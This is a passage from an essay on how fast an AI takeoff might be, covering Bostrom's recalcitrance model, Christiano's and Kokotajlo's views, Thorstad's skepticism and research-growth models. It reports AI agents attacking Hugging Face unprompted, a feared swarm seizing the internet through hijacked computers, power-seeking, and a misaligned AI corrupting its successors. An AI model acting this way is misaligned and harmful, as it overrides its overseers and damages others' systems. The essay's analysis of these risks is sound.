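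He also gives a worked example. Let *I* be the system's capacity and *c* the effort that comes from outside, which stays constant. Before the system contributes much to its own design, its capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, so Bostrom sets recalcitrance at 1/*I*. At the "crossover", the system's own effort equals the effort from outside. From then on,

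dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = (c + I) × I

Solving this from the crossover, where *I* = *c*, gives the time in months needed to reach any later capacity:

t = (18 / ln 2) × ln(2I / (I + c))

Bostrom is right that the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months and that capacity becomes infinite at 18 months, since *t* approaches 18 as *I* grows without limit. He also has capacity growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but by then it has grown only about 260-fold. It reaches a thousandfold at 17.97 months, some 19 hours before it becomes infinite. This small error doesn't affect his argument. Even this explosion takes 18 months, which makes it moderate by his own categories.

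Most of the speed comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. As the system improves, it adds more effort and makes each unit of effort achieve more. The table below keeps everything at the crossover the same, including the rate of improvement, and varies only how recalcitrance changes afterwards.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Next doubling | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
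| Falls as capacity rises (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 17.7 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to capacity | 15.4 months | 206 years | About 2,150 years |

So the equation fits every speed in Bostrom's classification, and he has to argue separately that recalcitrance will be low. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable but doesn't rule it out. One of his reasons is that unused resources may be available to the first human-level system. There may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of it at great speed. A system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks.

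In *Superintelligence 6*, a member of an online reading group found this case weak because such gains come only once and people have probably already used up most of them. The objection is now stronger for gains from reading, since developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the start. But a one-time gain can still cover much of a finite distance. Thorstad later criticised Bostrom's case in more detail.

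### A slow takeoff that is faster than today

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years is growth of about 19 percent a year. Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles every fifteen years, or grows by a little under 5 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

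Christiano expects a slower takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. Somebody will therefore build AI slightly below human level first, and its effect will be almost as large. By the time human-level AI arrives, weaker systems will already have transformed the world. Christiano sums this up as "slower takeoff means faster progress", in a passage that he and Yudkowsky later debated.

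Suppose two worlds both reach AI++ in 2045. In one, growth stays ordinary until 2044. In the other, the economy doubles between 2036 and 2040 and then grows even faster. The second world has the slow takeoff, but by 2040 it has changed far more than the first.

Christiano's definition doesn't measure the interval between AI and AI++. The four-year doubling could happen before any machine matches an average person in every area, and AI++ could then follow AI within months. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

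Economic output may also rise too late to serve as a warning. A machine that could break into most of the world's computers might exist before builders and hospitals had adopted similar technology, so output would hardly have changed. Christiano thought gradual change more likely, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

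### Warnings, mistakes and laws

Bostrom says a slow takeoff leaves plenty of time for the news to get out. In a moderate one, a company or a government might keep its progress secret. In a fast one, people might not notice anything unusual until it is too late. But if Christiano is right about weaker systems, people could get years of warning before a takeoff that lasts only months.

The claim that AI will eventually lead to superintelligence is compatible with a takeoff lasting ten days or four centuries. Someone who accepts only that claim therefore can't tell a government whether it will have time to react.

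Developers learn from failures by diagnosing and fixing them, then trying again, and each round takes time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky estimated that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. To move faster, he wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them. If each revision takes a year, a forty-year takeoff allows forty revisions, a four-year takeoff allows four, and a ten-day takeoff allows none.

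A long takeoff helps only if people survive the early failures and can learn from them about the later ones. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive people. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks the models of 2026 are far more informative.

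He also draws a lesson from an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Developers can learn from such an incident at any takeoff speed, but if the takeoff lasts only months, they may not have time to apply the lessons.

Häggström is less hopeful about what a slowdown can achieve. He compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. After Amodei's first essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the second, which offered a wait of only 14 days, he decided he should have written 85. Slowing down would be enough only if the fog cleared in the meantime, and Amodei is in effect betting that research on current models will clear it.

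Legislators act more slowly than engineers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a full day to say hello. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation had largely stalled by November 2026, though that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. An international agreement looked further off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, which China's *Global Times* called an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

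A forty-year takeoff would span about ten U.S. presidential elections. Congress could wait for a harm to occur, hold hearings, pass a law, and amend it after courts found faults in it. A two-year takeoff might not include a presidential election, so regulators would need their powers before it began.

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" is a rule of this kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that he recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, so officials could respond to faster progress without a new law.

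Such powers have a drawback if the takeoff turns out to be slow. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also feared that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Both problems could do serious harm over several decades. Someone who expects AI++ within two years has more reason to accept that risk.

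### When one project gets ahead

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether anyone gets one depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival. He looked at six twentieth-century technology races between great powers. The gap was one month for putting a person into space, 49 months for the atomic bomb, and 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads.

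If a takeoff lasts days, the leading project will almost certainly finish before its rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of months or years could have either outcome.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in 2026 that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose capability rises a hundredfold during a takeoff, at a steady percentage rate, and the leader stays one year ahead. In a forty-year takeoff, the leader is 12 percent more capable than its rival. In a four-year takeoff, it is 3.2 times as capable, and in a one-year takeoff, a hundred times as capable. Nobody knows how large a gap would allow world domination, but 12 percent seems too small and a hundredfold could well be enough. Two companies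 could then differ in power as much as Hanson expected only people many generations apart to differ.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the view, held by many people, that a gradual takeoff would be safe in this respect. People who hold this view expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade with each other and steal each other's technology. If one project got ahead, they expect the others would form coalitions against it.

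He defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A lead of three years at ten times the speed, or less than four months at a hundred times, would equal thirty years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. With a lead that long, an army of 1945 would have had little trouble defeating one of 1915. A leading project might keep its advantage by hoarding its innovations instead of selling them.

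The argument depends on how quickly secrets leak. If progress and leaks both speed up tenfold, the three-year lead shrinks to about four months, equivalent to only three years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo accepted that his argument fails if leaks speed up that much. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of the key arguments in his original post "importantly flawed", though he offered an improved version.

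Bostrom had already described another way for a gradual start to produce a decisive lead. Suppose two projects each need twelve months to go from human level to strong superintelligence, nine to reach the crossover and three more to finish, and one starts six months before the other. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which might be enough time to disable the rival project. A slow takeoff makes a decisive lead less likely, but relying on it to prevent one would be safer if the final stretch were slow too.

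### How much an extra year is worth

The urgency of safety research depends on when takeoff begins as well as how long it lasts. Suppose researchers need thirty years, from 2026 to 2056, to learn how to make a superintelligent system safe. If takeoff runs from 2090 to 2091, they finish decades before it begins, even though the takeoff is fast. If it runs from 2030 to 2070, they also finish in time, and they can do most of the work on real human-level systems. If it runs from 2030 to 2031, they finish 25 years too late.

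The claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive therefore doesn't make the work urgent, and neither does the claim that takeoff will be fast, without a date for when it starts. But if takeoff is fast, researchers have to do nearly all the work before it begins, when the systems they most need to understand don't yet exist.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown, arguing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wanted developers to use the time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. He believed that AI's help in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as the one in July might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent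 network of hijacked computers.

An extra year doubles the time available if critical capability is one year away, but adds only 2.5 percent if it is forty years away. Amodei's advice therefore depends on a short interval between current models and a dangerous level of capability. That level could come long before AI++, so his advice could be right even if getting from AI to AI++ then took a century.

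His later proposal for a waiting period would provide roughly the time he asked for, if Häggström is right to assume six more generations before the dangerous level. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, provided that developers can't make up the lost time in other ways.

Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little, because he doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them. The American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he wants, so he thinks a long enough slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have drawn up a plan for one. In "AI 2040", which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to avoid a race. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly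 about how long alignment research will take, so they could still disagree even if they knew exactly how long the takeoff would last.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought also give advice that depends on timing, but theirs covers more than alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, claims to resources in space, and the treatment of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing now rather than leaving all of these decisions to future AI systems, because some will come before such systems can help.

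If a century of progress took ten years, a crisis like the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have to fit into 31 hours to keep pace with everything else. At the ordinary rate, governments would face the same decisions over a hundred years and could learn from each before the next. The case for preparing for all of them at once therefore depends on progress being this fast. Such speed doesn't require AI++, since a large number of human-level AI researchers might accelerate science enough.

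### Advice that needs no timetable

Some recommendations hold however long the takeoff lasts, while others would be mistakes at the wrong speed.

| Recommendation | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Work out which goals a far-superhuman system should have | AI++ will exist some day |
| Work out what people would owe to digital minds | Digital minds may exist some day |
| Stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers | Current systems already do it |
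| Wait for harms, then legislate | Takeoff takes decades, and the early harms are reversible |
| Give regulators emergency powers in advance | Takeoff may take only a few years |
| Start a crash programme of safety research now | Takeoff may start soon and be short |

The claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive is enough to support the first recommendation, because a machine that nobody can correct would be as dangerous after a 400-year takeoff as after a short one. But a government can't use that claim to decide whether to pay for the work this year or leave it to a later generation. The second and third recommendations don't depend on the claim, so people who think AI++ is impossible could still support them.

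The last two require only that a short takeoff be possible, not that it be likely. Suppose that preparing in advance uses one unit of resources and would prevent a loss of a hundred units in a fast takeoff. Preparing is then worthwhile on average if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 1 percent. Critics can object that these numbers are invented, or that preparations such as emergency powers may themselves do harm. But this reasoning still requires an estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, and Chalmers's premises don't supply one, because they hold whether the takeoff lasts ten days or a century.

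## 2022 to 2026: what skeptics deny and what they grant

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion deserves little credence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he called the growth assumptions behind it "implausible". In the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024, he called them "undersupported", a weaker charge because an assumption can lack support and still be true. But he also wrote there that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

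Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until this growth causes a fundamental break in human history. By then, according to the hypothesis, the machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and our fate will depend on them. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, so he does not dispute Chalmers's first premise.

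Thorstad insists that the growth has to last because rapid growth often doesn't. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Whether growth is accelerating depends on how one measures it. If intelligence rises by 10 percent every year, the absolute gain grows each year but the percentage gain stays the same. In the paper, Thorstad counts "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth" as satisfying the hypothesis. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that accelerating growth typically means growth faster than exponential. Improvement by a steady percentage therefore fits the paper's definition but not the interview's.

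### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first places the burden of proof on those who predict growth this fast for this long. He considers their claim extraordinary and thinks people should give it little credence until someone produces extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He says this difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so machine researchers would face it too.

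His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, as in the earlier calculations about the share of each cycle that can't speed up. The fourth is physical, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

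The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because Thorstad measures progress in Elo points, a logarithmic scale that Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 40 points every year improves its odds exponentially, by about 26 percent a year, or a hundredfold in twenty years. This objection doesn't obviously apply to the evidence from weather forecasts or oil reservoirs.

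### Turing as evidence

Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, which was meant to support the proportionality thesis. He argues that the comparison covers a single moment, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of machines, as it must. The example also favours the thesis, because it comes from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad grants that research in a new field can bring constant or increasing returns.

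He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, but he would then have to compare Turing with the machines he designed, which arguably had no design ability. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better than an average person at designing such systems.

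Both objections seem right. Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold forever, since 49 generations are enough if each gains 10 percent, but the Turing example is evidence about one generation at most. These objections also apply more widely than Thorstad's doubts about growth rates. Even someone who expects each machine to take thirty years to design the next needs a reason to believe that it can, and the Turing example was a large part of the reason Chalmers gave.

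Thorstad also notices that the argument doesn't establish how fast the improvements come. He says the proportionality thesis leads to an explosion only if they come "quickly enough".

### Growth at 9.6 percent a year

In *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, Harris says that people who hold the hypothesis typically expect AI to leave even the cleverest humans far behind within "years or months at the most", which is the fast-takeoff claim. Thorstad gives no limit in years, but two of his examples suggest the timescale he has in mind. A thousandfold gain in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. He treats even twenty years as a reason why most authors assume faster-than-exponential growth.

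But twenty years fits easily into Chalmers's "within decades". With a hundredfold gain standing in for the distance to AI++, as in Chalmers's own example, premise 3 needs much less:

| Steady growth | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 233 years | 349 years |
| 5.3 percent a year | 89 years | 134 years |
| 9.6 percent a year | 50 years | 75 years |
| 26 percent a year | 20 years | 30 years |
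| Doubling every two years | 13 years | 20 years |

A hundredfold gain in fifty years requires growth of only about 9.6 percent a year. That is roughly one of Chalmers's 10 percent generations every year, at a constant pace. If "decades" can mean ninety years, a little over 5 percent a year is enough. So even if Thorstad proved that intelligence will never grow faster than exponentially, premise 3 could still be true.

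Such a proof wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because a steady growth rate can be very high. If machines became 4.6 times as intelligent every year, they would be about 100 times as intelligent after three years, even though the percentage growth rate stayed constant. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his doubts about how high the rate can go, as well as his doubts about whether it will rise.

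Growth can also accelerate without becoming hyperbolic, meaning without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord describes a neglected class of cases in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but too slowly to be hyperbolic. In the simplest case, the rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the level already reached. On one such path, growth starts at 2 percent a year and reaches about 11 percent by the time of the hundredfold gain. That gain takes 86 years, compared with more than 230 at a constant 2 percent.

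### How much of the doubt survives

The demand for extraordinary evidence is much weaker when the claim is growth of 9.6 percent a year. A commenter on Harris's summary pointed out that China's economy grew at 10 percent a year or more in the 2000s. Growth at that rate for fifty years would be unusual, but Thorstad's own transistor figures amount to 41 percent a year for fifty years.

The same figures weaken the argument that ideas get harder to find. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but the doublings continued because companies spent far more on it. Thorstad says they can't keep this up. He may be right about human researchers, but machines could supply the extra effort. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human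 cognitive labour. A reader commenting on *Summary*, another forum post about Thorstad's paper, argued that improvement can speed up even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, provided that the output of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

A defender of the paper reasonably replied to a similar point under Harris's summary that diminishing returns are one of five reasons for doubt and aren't meant to be decisive, since anyone can overcome them in theory by assuming stronger growth. Proponents still have to show that the stronger growth will occur.

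Bottlenecks matter much less for the weaker claim. Steady growth doesn't require any process to speed up, so a factory that takes a year to build in every cycle could still fit a fifty-year schedule. But if machines improve by only 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold gain would take 98 years with a two-year wait each time. Physical limits could defeat premise 3 however fast or slow the growth if they stop intelligence short of a hundredfold gain, but we can't infer where intelligence would stop from a limit on the size of transistors.

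The most serious remaining problem is that intelligence grows slowly relative to computing power, and how serious this is depends on how slowly it grows. If intelligence had grown as the square root of the number of transistors, the increase in transistors since 1972 would have made computers about 5,700 times more intelligent. With the cube root, they would be about 320 times more intelligent, and with the fourth root about 75 times. So intelligence could lag far behind hardware and still rise a hundredfold in fifty years, if hardware kept growing at its old rate. If instead each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of intelligence, the percentage gains keep shrinking and "within decades" looks doubtful.

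### The best reply and Thorstad's answer

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, separate a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version has much better arguments and is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth.

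In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad described the weak version as the claim that AI will improve until it reaches the human level, without accelerating or going orders of magnitude further. He called this "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said. He said that until very recently everybody agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth.

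Thorstad is right that arguments for a weak claim don't establish a strong one. But his history doesn't fit Chalmers, whose 2010 definition covered machines designing better machines whether or not a speed explosion came with it. Chalmers's 2010 premises fall between the two hypotheses Thorstad describes, since they imply that machines go far beyond the human level but not that their progress accelerates. Someone who defends that position in 2026 retracts nothing Chalmers said in 2010, though they claim less than Bostrom or Yudkowsky did.

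The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* gives up more of the old claim than Kirk-Giannini and Davidson do. The speaker considers the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

Readers of *Rebooting the Singularity* also argued about whether copying AI researchers is as good as hiring people. One objected that two copies of the same system don't bring different ideas and training, as two new colleagues would. In reply, one of the paper's two authors imagined a machine that copies a talented researcher called Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. If so, a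 laboratory can't multiply its research effort just by buying more chips, and each generation will take longer.

People also disagreed about where the break in history would come. A reader of *Summary* asked why growth would have to continue for so long, since people would lose control of their future once machines surpassed them. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. In Chalmers's terms, the reader puts the break near AI+ and Thorstad puts it near AI++. If the reader is right, premise 2 matters more than premise 3, and Thorstad's doubts about growth across many orders of magnitude don't apply to premise 2. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

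### Where the skeptics part company with Chalmers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a different kind of skepticism, about AI's effects on society. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the possibility that AI is a normal technology as one in which human-level AI has profound effects, but none larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and societies can adapt without large disruptions. This view could be true even if machines became more intelligent than any person.

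Ord is a much milder skeptic. He thinks explosive growth is possible, but that growth towards infinity is "harder to achieve than would be expected" from recent economic models.

| The skeptic grants | The skeptic denies | What this affects in Chalmers's argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI++ at some time, as Hanson does | An explosion | "Soon after" in premises 2 and 3, if the steps take longer than decades; otherwise nothing |
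| AI+ | AI++, because gains level off as McDermott suggested | Premise 3 itself, at any speed |
| The argument as it stands | That no defeater will occur, which was Prinz's worry | "Absent defeaters", and so the forecast |
| Explosive growth, as Ord does | That growth towards infinity is easy to achieve | Nothing |
| Human-level AI with effects like the internet's, as in *AI as Normal Technology* | Disruption too large or fast for societies to adapt to | "Soon after" in premises 2 and 3, if AI+ or AI++ would be very disruptive |

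Thorstad's paper is compatible with the first row, since AI++ could still arrive after centuries of slow growth. He doesn't commit himself to it.

### The dangers each skeptic still has to answer

A skeptic who accepts AI++ but not an explosion still has to deal with the argument from power-seeking. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present the argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways while pursuing their goals. This argument doesn't depend on how long the systems took to build. Ord mentions that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it, a danger that can also arise at any speed. A fifty-year takeoff gives people more chances to notice the corruption, but it includes as many handovers from one machine to the next as a faster takeoff.

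Thorstad thinks that people who argue that AI threatens catastrophe even without an intelligence explosion also have to explain how one AI system could come to dominate the world when slower progress gives its rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. They have to explain, too, why anyone should act now, when later generations will know more and safety methods that suit today's systems may be useless for later ones.

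The point about rivals is strong, but the one about acting now holds only if takeoff starts late. If a fifty-year takeoff begins in 2030, the first dangerous machines could appear within the careers of people already working on AI safety.

Someone who accepts AI+ but not AI++ still has to consider how many AI+ machines there could be. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues for ten years, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand. Suppose progress stops at a machine slightly more intelligent than any human, and its costs fall at the same rate. After ten years, the money that once paid for one such machine would pay for about a million.

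A million machines of that kind might still be unable to destroy humanity. Thorstad discusses an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, who replaces Bostrom's cognitive superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that it is very hard to cause an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He says that even someone who set off every existing nuclear weapon to kill everyone would probably fail. A proponent who gives up AI++ therefore has to describe in some detail how machines with ordinary abilities would cause such a catastrophe. Many lesser disasters would still be terrible.

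A skeptic who expects a defeater has not rebutted any argument about risk. If there is an 80 percent chance that something stops AI++ from arriving, there is still a 20 percent chance that it arrives, and it would be no safer if it did. The kind of defeater also matters. A nuclear war would be no comfort, and a ban works only if governments impose it and keep enforcing it, which they have little reason to do unless they take the danger seriously.

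Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, would weaken the case for extinction risk the most. If societies can adapt to AI without large disruptions, AI won't wipe them out, so a proponent has to dispute that description and can't just add a slower timetable to the old argument. Smaller dangers remain. In the interview, Thorstad said AI safety should cover the militarisation of AI and massive theft of information by foreign governments. He complained that the attention paid to human extinction makes it harder to find money for these problems.

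## 2023 to 2026: estimating the interval with growth models and laboratory data

Thorstad and the people he criticises disagree mainly about how quickly research gets harder, and most of their evidence comes from drugs, computer chips and chess. Since 2023, economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how quickly this happens in AI research itself. They model software as improving continuously, instead of adding up generation times. The length of a takeoff then depends on how fast software is improving at the start and on how that rate changes.

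Let *S* be the capability of AI software. If AI systems do the research, better software means more research effort, and a simple version of the model is

dS/dt = k × S^(1+a)

With *S* = 1 at the start, *k* is the initial growth rate and *a* determines what happens to it afterwards. If *a* is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as software improves, and *S* becomes infinite at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's equations. If *a* is zero, growth is exponential. If *a* is below zero, growth keeps slowing but never stops, so *S* still passes every finite level eventually. The time to a hundredfold gain is

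t = (1 − 100^(−a)) / (a × k)

or (ln 100)/k when *a* is zero.

| Growth at the start | a = 0.3 | a = 0 | a = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in two years | 7 years | 13 years | 29 years |
| 5 percent a year | 50 years | 92 years | 199 years |

Software growth that accelerates toward an explosion can take longer to reach a given level than growth that slows down. Software that starts growing at 5 percent a year with *a* = 0.3 would reach infinity in finite time, but it needs 50 years for its first hundredfold gain. Software that starts at a rate of doubling every two years with *a* = −0.3 makes the same gain in 29 years, although by then it is growing only a quarter as fast as at the start. The sign of *a* therefore determines whether there is an explosion, but not whether Chalmers's "within decades" is met.

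The model also sets no limit on how much software can improve. If software can't become more than fifty times better, all six figures are wrong, and progress levels off as McDermott suggested.

### Returns to research

The value of *a* combines the two quantities in Bostrom's equation, effort and difficulty. Economists usually estimate it through the returns to research, *r*. When the total amount of research done so far doubles, software capability doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than pays for the next one, because the better software supplies more than enough extra research effort. If researchers never duplicate each other's work,

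a = 1 − 1/r

so *a* = 0.3 corresponds to returns of about 1.43, and *a* = −0.3 to about 0.77. Duplicated work brings *a* closer to zero without changing its sign.

Davidson's 2023 model, which produced the three-year forecast described earlier, was an early formal attempt at this kind of estimate. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth considered the narrower case in which AI has already automated all AI research, and worked out what returns an explosion would then require. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the range of estimates included values below it. Ho and Whitfill had little confidence in the data, because nobody has good measures of research effort or progress in these fields.

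In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) went on to estimate how dramatic an explosion would be. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The commenter thought crude estimates could be useful, but worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. That worry applies to most of this literature, because working out what follows from a value of *r* doesn't make a guess about *r* more reliable.

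### Fifteen percent a point

An estimate of today's feedback doesn't need to assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and every other outside input stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

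- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They put the first factor at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. Almost no direct evidence exists for the second, so they solve for the value that would bring the product to 1. To reach that value, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

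They then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers report. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold over the whole period, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

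Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. The conclusion is also stronger because labour is only one input to research. By one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

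But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the whole period than about the most recent models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note about an earlier version of the paper. In that note, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

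The 9 percent figure also fits a takeoff within decades. It implies that the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, which corresponds to *a* = −0.44 if researchers never duplicate work. Suppose staff and computing power stop growing at a time when algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year. A further hundredfold gain in efficiency would then take 90 years without help from AI. With feedback as strong as the 9 percent figure implies, it would take about 13 years, even though that feedback is too weak to cause an explosion.

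### What the laboratories have measured

Most figures on the pace of AI research come from the companies that do it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several.

| Measure | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| The same kind of estimate from a wider group of technical workers | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
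| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | Up about 8 times from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often the AI beat human researchers at research decisions | Anthropic | 64 percent in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025 |
| Share of research computing power used to run AI coding systems internally | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |

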